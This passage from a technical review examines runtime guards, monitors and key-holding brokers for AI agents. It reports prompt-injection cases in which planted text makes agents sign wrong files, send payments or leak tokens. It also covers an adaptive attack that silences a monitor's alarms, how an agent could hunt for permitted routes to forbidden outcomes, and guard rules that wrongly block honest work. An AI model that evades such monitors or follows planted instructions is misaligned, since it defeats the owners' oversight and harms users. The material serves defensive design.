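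A monitor can still prevent such a leak by enforcing a stricter policy that also forbids some harmless runs. The two-state guard does this, and a limit on PIN queries does something similar. Fred Schneider notes that the stricter policy may have serious drawbacks; in the extreme case, it forbids every run.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) point out in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that a monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can block the step that causes the violation. For example, it can refuse logins for three minutes after a failed attempt, but it cannot guarantee an answer within three minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing. *More Enforceable Security Policies* examines monitors that can drop or insert single actions without ending the program, which lets them enforce more policies. Many guards for AI agents drop single actions, refusing one call and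 letting the agent try another.

### Deciding which tools may share a session

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor applies taint both before and during a session. Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, describe it in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. Each tool has a policy that includes a sensitivity level: public, internal, confidential or restricted. Before a session starts, the Compositor looks at all the tools the agent has requested and gives the session the highest level among them:

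C_session = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

It combines the other settings just as cautiously, so adding a tool can tighten the session's rules but never relax them. If any tool's policy forbids sending data outside, the ban covers the whole session. The session may run only in network zones that every tool permits.

Checking tools in pairs is not enough. Suppose one tool may run only in zones A and B, another only in B and C, and a third only in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

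In its strict mode, the Compositor rejects a session if any tool has a lower level than the session as a whole. Its looser mode drops that rule but still keeps data above the public level away from tools that send data outside. The researchers wrote 16 policies covering 32 tools and tried every combination of two or three policies:

| Mode | Pairs blocked | Triples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 535 of 560 (95.5%) |
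| Looser | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

These are not detection rates. No agent took part, and nobody counted how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous. The percentages depend entirely on how the researchers assigned the levels. In the looser mode, for instance, 12 policies that send nothing outside can combine freely, and so can three public ones that do send. The remaining policy, for email, combines with nothing. The number of permitted pairs is therefore

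(12 × 11) / 2 + (3 × 2) / 2 = 66 + 3 = 69,

which leaves 51 blocked. A different catalogue of tools would give different results.

Such a guard can also rule out a lot of work. The catalogue classes reading files as confidential and fetching web pages as outbound, so neither mode lets an agent do both in one session. Yet 22 of the 32 tools imitate those of a working coding agent, which often needs to do both. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions. The label then has to stay with the data from one session to the next. The Compositor accepts a starting label for incoming data, but treats the data as public if nobody supplies one.

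During a session, the Compositor tracks the data the agent reads. In one published example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then employees' salaries, and finally tries to upload a file. The Compositor blocks the upload and ends the session. But the first-stage rules should have prevented this session from starting, because it combines a confidential database tool with an outbound upload tool. The example illustrates the second stage but doesn't test how the two stages work together.

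The researchers defend the strictness by arguing that if the Compositor blocks a legitimate job, someone can correct the policy, but nobody can recall leaked data. That is a good argument for strict defaults, though it weakens if people respond to constant refusals by switching the guard off.

### Sequence rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed records of past runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about earlier events, to test whether such rules catch real attacks. They used the 483 attacks from STAC and about 6,800 runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, where an agent does tasks such as banking and office work. In the attacked AgentDojo runs, the agent's data contains planted instructions.

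The researchers wrote five rules of the same form:

risky action on x ⇒ somebody approved x earlier

The rules covered deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out and changing settings. They flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%), but they also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

That false alarm rate would swamp the real alarms wherever attacks are rare. If one run in 100 were a successful attack and the rest were honest, the share of alarms that were genuine would be

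(0.01 × 0.701) / (0.01 × 0.701 + 0.99 × 0.293) ≈ 0.024,

or about one in 42. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so the runs contain no approvals. This put the rules at a disadvantage, because without approvals they flagged every risky action, just as a list of risky actions would. On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of honest runs. Approvals are much more common when the user stays in the conversation. In 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything.

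A rule that used the recorded history did better, flagging a payment only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account's records. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, though it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 honest runs, but across 700 honest runs by many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

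### Guards on working agents

A recorded run can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four simple checks between an agent and the airline booking tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Those tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids, and 78% of the agent's failures produced no error message. The checks raised the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain, so a guard can help an agent do its job. Almost all the benefit came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it refused a call, while another check was right only 5% of the time.

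Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a stricter guard using Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Its rules can require that something happened earlier, or that a condition has held ever since. It allows a call only if

(some rule permits it) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check failed to run).

The researchers proved that, for any history of calls, the program's decision matches the meaning of the written rules. Like the proofs about HSMs, this proof covers only the written policy and depends on accurate inputs. LEANGUARD takes its facts from the company's database and ignores the agent's claims. A customer's confirmation counts only once and only for the exact action the customer saw.

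The researchers tested five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on retail, airline and telecom tasks. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that succeeded and changed data; with it, they made none. The same policy defines which calls are forbidden and which ones the guard blocks, so this result mainly confirms that no call bypassed the guard.

The guard's effect on legitimate work is more informative. When LEANGUARD explained its refusals, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As a rough second check, a language model compared the conversations with the benchmark's original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with it, though some of the flags were mistaken.

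Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped, 411 came in the wrong order. In most of those 411, the agent had tried to act before checking the customer's identity or reading the record. Most of the other calls were malformed, unauthorised or forbidden regardless of order.

Sankar and colleagues also tested the guard against prompt injection. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in data the agent read. But the agents had permission only to read, so their success rate on honest tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test, because honest work there rarely required changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while agents still completed about 75% of honest tasks.

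### Rules that block honest work

Company policies are usually written in ordinary prose, and somebody has to turn them into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model do this and counted how often the rules were faulty. One retail policy required agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools needed to identify the customer, so no conversation could have got past the start.

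NOMOS catches this by checking whether a rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it. With this and similar checks, it repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%). Other faults appear only in use. One telecom policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

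Two rules that are sound on their own can also conflict. If each blocks a tool that the agent needs to satisfy the other, the agent can never satisfy either, and NOMOS does not detect this. A model checker can look for wanted states that the rules make unreachable, as well as for call sequences that reach a forbidden state.

With the repaired rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, though the total number of data-changing calls also fell, from 353 to 116. The side effects were much worse on some of the AgentDojo tasks. In the Slack messaging tasks, correcting one rule that had never taken effect stopped attacks that had succeeded in 15 of 105 trials, but it also reduced success on honest tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

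Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all of this loss to tasks where the agent must act on something it has read, such as paying the account number on a bill. A planted instruction also supplies an account number, so a rule that allows payments only to payees the user has named or paid before will block both the attack and the honest payment.

### Failures between protocols

A guard may also have access to only part of a sequence, because agents often use one protocol to reach tools and another to pass work to other agents. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the specifications of five such protocols into formal models. A model checker then searched for violations within 12 operations and found 35 weaknesses in the individual specifications. Tests on actual software confirmed 12 of them.

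The researchers next combined protocols in eight pairings, some of them two copies of the same protocol, and checked 43 security requirements. Thirty of the requirements failed, all because the protocols were combined. Typically, one protocol passed on content that the other treated as an instruction or a grant of authority. The wrap-then-decrypt attack on PKCS#11 relied on a similar confusion. None of the protocols specifies which component should prevent such failures.

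The results show that securing each protocol separately would not be enough, but the 30 failures do not measure how many deployed systems are vulnerable. The researchers derived the requirements from their own list of what a safe combination should guarantee, and they tested only two of the eight pairings on actual software. The searches were also short, so the 13 requirements that passed might fail over longer sequences.

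### Careless agents and determined searchers

Most of this evidence concerns agents that made mistakes or followed planted instructions. No agent in these tests was asked to study the guard's rules and look for a permitted route to a forbidden outcome.

The success rates are therefore weak evidence about an agent that does search. A rule that catches 70% of harmful actions will stop roughly 70% of those a careless agent attempts, but a determined searcher will look for the other 30%. A guarantee that covers every sequence is better evidence that a rule will stop a searcher. The two-state guard will not let an agent send anything after reading confidential data, however long it searches, as long as the labels are right and every call goes through the guard. The Compositor's barrier between sensitive data and outbound tools gives an equally strong guarantee under the same conditions.

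Kekatos and colleagues tested their monitor against an attacker who adapts to it. Their payment rule relied on account records, and a similar rule for email relied on the user's contacts. To each flagged run, they added one line that an attacker could plant and that the monitor would mistake for a genuine record. This suppressed 94% of the payment alarms and 99% of the email alarms. They then changed the rules to accept only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made, and the planted lines no longer suppressed any alarms. Detection and false alarms on the original runs did not change, so tests without the planted lines would not have revealed the weakness in the first version. The new rules would not stop an attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookups.

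Some design choices also suit one threat better than the other. If one of the airline checks by Reddy and colleagues crashes, the call goes ahead. That avoids disrupting honest work but is a poor defense against someone trying to crash the check. LEANGUARD refuses the call instead. Its explanations helped agents correct refused calls, and the number they later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. The same explanations would help someone looking for loopholes learn the policy, much as the HSM's error messages helped a caller narrow down a PIN.

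LEANGUARD's proof establishes that every decision follows the policy, but it leaves open the main question from the HSM cases, which is whether permitted calls can add up to something the owner wanted to prevent. In the AgentDojo banking tests, NOMOS refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 trials, the agent made the payment requested in the planted instructions, sending the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

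To rule out such outcomes, an owner would have to list them and search every sequence of calls the policy permits, as Delaune and colleagues did for PKCS#11. The search requires knowing what each tool does, which is feasible for a tool that sends one kind of message but not for one that runs any command it receives. In the attacks on LEANGUARD, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model.

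## Brokers that hold keys for AI agents

Working out what a series of tool calls can achieve is much easier when each tool does one narrow thing. Some brokers offer such tools. An agent can ask the broker to send a request or sign a document, but it never gets the key that the action requires.

### Why agents get actions instead of keys

Many agents still hold keys themselves. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company with nine agents, where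 an audit found 12 keys in one agent's settings file.

Keys stored this way are easy to steal. Ganesan reports that in 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools installed there to help search for them.

Prompt injection adds another route. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in an earlier design, an attacker could expose access tokens just by planting text that convinced Claude to read its own environment. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but Anthropic objected that this assumes Claude can't do certain things with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. The company instead put the tokens where code written by Claude could not reach them. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar product, in which an isolated environment contains only a placeholder and a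 proxy outside it adds the real credential to requests for matching addresses.

### The confused deputy

Hiding a key from a program does not stop someone else from getting the program to use it. The classic example is a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A user could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

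The user never had permission to change the billing file. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one to use for each file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a new permission.

The paper's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had one. Handles in brokers work in much the same way.

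*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gives what Rajani, Garg and Rezk believe is the first formal definition of confused deputy attacks, and proves that capabilities cannot prevent them all. A caller who can't hand the deputy a capability may still supply input that influences the deputy's choice among its own resources. The researchers found restrictions on programs that close this gap, but these would make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is to track where data came from, as taint tracking does.

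An AI agent is unusually easy to confuse in this way because it acts with its owner's authority while reading text from strangers, and it has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. When it passes on a request planted in that text, the broker receives a valid call from a trusted session.

### Non-disclosure and proper use

A broker's owner therefore needs two guarantees. Non-disclosure means that the agent never learns the key. Proper use means that the broker never uses the key for a forbidden purpose. Each has its own set of forbidden states, so if R is again the set of reachable states, the owner wants

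R ∩ F_leak = ∅  and  R ∩ F_misuse = ∅.

Proper use depends on non-disclosure, because an agent that knows the key can bypass the broker. But non-disclosure does not guarantee proper use. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes an experiment in which the signing key was kept behind an HSM interface, the other protections were switched off, and planted text told agents to sign the wrong file. The agents did so in 18 of 108 trials, although the key was never exposed. In another 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file and the planted text asked for the key itself. Eight of these attacks succeeded. None succeeded when the key was in the HSM, because there was no file to read.

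In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, a poster about the project, Sambrook attributes the problem to older keystores being built for predictable applications. This is only partly right. Designers of security APIs already assumed a hostile caller, but PKCS#11 focused on keeping keys secret and let a logged-in program use them freely.

The four designs below all aim at non-disclosure. They differ much more in how closely they control use.

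### Checking the destination

The credential proxy described by Maiti has the loosest controls. It is a small program that runs beside each agent and holds the agent's credentials for services such as code hosting and AI models. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy adds one and forwards the request. The proxy checks that the destination is on an approved list, that the request is not too large, and that the agent is not sending requests too fast. The only state it needs for these checks is a record of recent requests.

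Maiti claims that someone who takes over the agent gets "the proxy interface, not the raw credentials". This claim is about keeping the credentials secret, and none of the three checks concerns what a request does when it arrives. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, which recommends the same kind of proxy, warns that "the agent can send data to any allowed domain".

The paper reports results from 90 days of operation, but they don't measure how well the proxy works. Although the abstract describes the whole architecture as deployed, the paper's history of the company's machines lists the proxy as part of a system the company was still moving to, and the latest machines still kept credentials in files.

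### Checking the shape of a request

CapSeal, by Jin and colleagues, also checks the contents of the request. Its five operations open a session, request a handle, use the handle, revoke it, and export proof of what happened. The broker keeps the records it needs to check sessions, replays, expiry dates and quotas, as well as a tamper-evident log.

A handle for web requests fixes the method, address and path, and can require the body to fit a template. A handle for running commands on a remote machine fixes the machine, the user account and the start of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the size of the output. Before connecting, the broker checks the remote machine's own key to confirm its identity.

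The broker runs the remote command itself. Some existing tools instead let the agent request signatures for logging in, but Jin and colleagues thought the limits on such a service would be too hard to enforce.

When an agent requests a handle, it proposes the handle's limits, and the owner's policy allows the request, refuses it or requires further approval. A carelessly written policy could allow a handle that is much too broad, and every later check, even if it worked correctly, would enforce only those broad limits.

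The researchers tested a prototype of CapSeal against two systems that gave agents the credentials directly. Those systems leaked the web key in every trial that tried to extract it, and CapSeal never did. In the tests of unauthorised use, no attack succeeded against any of the three systems, so these tests give no evidence that CapSeal prevents such use better than the other two. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and completed all the legitimate tasks. The paper states CapSeal's security goals as conditional claims, without a proof.

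### Checking the exact content

Sambrook and Sovio designed their broker for signing, where the owner sometimes knows the exact result in advance. The agent can make six calls, which list keys, read a file, fetch a web page, and sign a file, a code change or an email. Only the operator's software can make the calls that start a session, set its context, register the document to sign or approve a waiting request.

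Before the agent reads anything, the operator can register the document's hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with a different document. If h is the registered hash, the broker signs a document m only if

SHA-256(m) = h,

where SHA-256 is the function that computes the hash. Planted text may still convince the agent to submit something else, but the broker will refuse to sign it. The check doesn't depend on why the agent made the request or how it explains itself.

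The broker also stores the user's original request, which the agent cannot change, along with the session's expiry time and the number of signatures left. Once the agent fetches a web page, the broker marks the session as tainted, and a person then has to approve any signature. Stored data does not carry this mark, so an owner who lets the agent save files would need to store the mark with them.

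Often there is no document to register. If the user asks for a bug fix, the agent has to write it before anyone can compute its hash. In that case, a language model compares the planned action with the user's request, and a person must approve whatever the model lets through. The model receives details such as the tool and the file name, but not the document. It blocked all 60 attacks in which the wrong file had an unrelated name, but none of the 60 in which the file had a plausible name. Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on the model for any guarantee and use it only to reduce the number of requests a person has to review.

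With a registered hash and all the protections on, none of 144 attacks succeeded, compared with 26 of 144 without them. The broker also blocked none of the 10 honest tasks that the agents attempted with the protections on. These tests used three models that tend to obey planted instructions, and the researchers excluded a fourth that nearly always refused. Excluding it was reasonable because a model that refuses the attack doesn't test the broker.

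The evidence about human approval is much weaker. In the attacks without a registered hash, requests for approval timed out, which counted as a refusal. In the honest version of that task, the test software approved the requests automatically. The tests confirm that the broker waits for an answer but do not show whether a person would give the right one. The design has no formal proof, although the hash comparison is simple enough to verify by reading the code.

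### A mandate signed by a person

Ganesan models the Agent Authenticator on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key for each website. The browser determines which site a key is for, so a person fooled by a fake site cannot use the real site's key there. The Agent Authenticator would be a separate program that keeps a key in secure hardware for each combination of agent and service. The software that runs the agent would read the service's address from the live connection, so the agent could request an action but could not choose the address that goes into the signature.

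The limits are in a mandate, a statement that a person signs with their own passkey. It lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and any actions that need approval each time. The authenticator checks the mandate before signing, records what it signed or refused, and increases a counter with every signature.

The service then runs its own checks, including whether the counter has risen since the last request. If it hasn't, somebody may have copied the key, so the service revokes the key. Under CapSeal or the credential proxy, by contrast, an outside service receives an ordinary credential and cannot check the agent's limits.

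An agent may pass work to another agent only if its mandate allows this, and the second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first's:

P_child ⊆ P_parent

The second agent gets its own key, so no key has to be copied.

As of November 2026, the Agent Authenticator was only a design. Ganesan argues informally that it would have blocked three of five recent incidents and contained the other two, and calls these judgements qualitative. Ganesan plans to build it and use the Tamarin prover to check, among other things, that delegation can only narrow permissions. Ganesan concedes that planted instructions could still make an agent misuse any service its mandate allows it to use.

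### How the brokers compare with HSMs

| Feature | HSMs | Brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Key export | Calls that wrap keys for backup or sharing | No call that lets the agent export a key |
| Changeable permissions | Callers could often change a key's attributes | Fixed by the operator or a signed mandate, though a CapSeal agent can request new handles |
| Roles | Often only a user and a security officer | Separate operator calls in the signing broker, and a human approver in the Agent Authenticator |
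| Delegation | Sharing a key gives the recipient the key itself | A new key with narrower permissions in the Agent Authenticator |
| Several interfaces | Rules in the outer software could be missing from the layer below | Ordinary signing tools can bypass the signing broker |

The largest difference from HSMs is the lack of key export. HSM owners need backups because losing an encryption key means losing the data encrypted under it. An agent's credential usually only proves who is calling, so if it is lost, the service can issue another. Brokers can therefore often omit key export, which caused most of the trouble in PKCS#11.

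Brokers have also made progress on permissions and roles. The signing broker does not let the agent make the calls that set limits, much as Focardi and Luccio kept key managers' accounts away from everyday applications. Sambrook and Sovio tried 20 times to change the stored user request after the session had started, and failed each time.

Otsuka and colleagues agree that each step of delegation should narrow an agent's permissions, but they found no deployed standard for checking this along a chain of several agents. A service at the end of the chain may therefore be unable to verify that the person at the start authorised the action.

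Having several interfaces causes almost the same problem for brokers as it did for HSMs. Programmers can configure standard tools to sign code changes directly with a key in an HSM, which is convenient for people but skips all of the broker's checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore insist that direct signing and signing through the broker must never share a key.

### Few calls and no export

A sceptic could object that the HSM failures have little to do with these brokers, because an agent that has no key-export call cannot use wrap-then-decrypt.

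This objection is largely right about non-disclosure. In the notation that Delaune and colleagues used for PKCS#11, a call is a rule T ; L → T′ ; L′, where T′ is what the caller learns. If T′ never contains the key or anything that would let the caller recover it, no sequence of calls can reveal the key, so a reviewer can check each call separately. The main complication is that a service's reply might contain the credential or something equally useful. Jin and colleagues' non-disclosure goal also covers such substitutes, including reusable session tokens.

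For proper use, the objection is much weaker, because a broker's few calls can reach very large systems. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, point out that agents' tools can change files, send emails and run commands. They argue that defending each component separately is not enough. The full state is therefore a pair,

(b, w),

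where b is the broker's own record and w is the state of everything its calls can affect. The broker bases its decision on b and the request, but whether the outcome is forbidden may depend on w. Other people and programs can also change w between calls.

In a 2025 incident listed by Ganesan, a malicious post in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker didn't need to steal the agent's token, because it already gave the agent access to every repository the user could reach. A mandate limited to the right repositories could have prevented this, but a broker that only hid the token would not have.

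Outside state can also change after someone has approved it. Sambrook and Sovio cite a 2025 flaw in a programming tool. The tool prompted the user to approve a configuration once, then kept accepting it by name after its contents had changed.

How much the HSM lesson applies thus depends on what the broker's calls do. When the signing broker has a registered hash, the forbidden outcome is a signature on any other document. The broker can detect that by comparing the request with its own record, so w does not matter. At the other extreme, a proxy that accepts any request to a code hosting service has only one kind of call. Counting kinds of call would make it look safer than the signing broker, but that one call gives access to most of what the service can do.

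### Questions for a reviewer

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that designers should apply rules that have guided computer security since the 1970s. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Another is complete mediation, which means checking every access and not just the first. The HSM cases and the broker designs suggest more specific questions:

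| Question | Design rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Can any reply contain the key or something equally useful? | Remove credentials and reusable tokens from replies | Jin and colleagues |
| What could the agent do wrong without learning the key? | List forbidden uses separately, and test them with the key protected | Sambrook and Sovio |
| Whose authority does each action use? | Make the program specify it for every action | Hardy |
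| Who determines where a request or signature goes? | Let trusted software supply the address | Ganesan |
| Can the agent change its own limits? | Keep calls that set limits out of its reach | Sambrook and Sovio |
| Does the broker check every call or only the first? | Check each one against the current policy | Zhang and colleagues |
| Is there another route to the same key? | Give each route its own key | Sambrook and Sovio |
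| Can a second agent do more than the one that delegated to it? | Narrow permissions at every step | Otsuka and colleagues |
| What could many permitted answers reveal together? | Remove the leak if possible, since query limits may only slow it | Bond and Zieliński |
| What else can the call change? | Narrow the call until someone can describe all its effects | Kim and colleagues, for the problem |

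The last question is the hardest, and it has no good answer for some useful tasks. An owner who wants an agent to handle whatever arrives in an inbox cannot list the right actions beforehand. Sambrook and Sovio and Ganesan both turn to human approval in such cases, and both warn that people who receive too many requests may approve them unread. Registering exact documents where possible limits approval requests to the cases that need them.

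The answers can also go out of date even if the broker doesn't change. Hardy's compiler became unsafe when it gained a permission. Similarly, an outside service can add a function that an existing credential already covers. A new model can also find uses for a permission that the old one missed, which was Anthropic's reason for not relying on narrow tokens alone. An owner should repeat the review after any of these changes.
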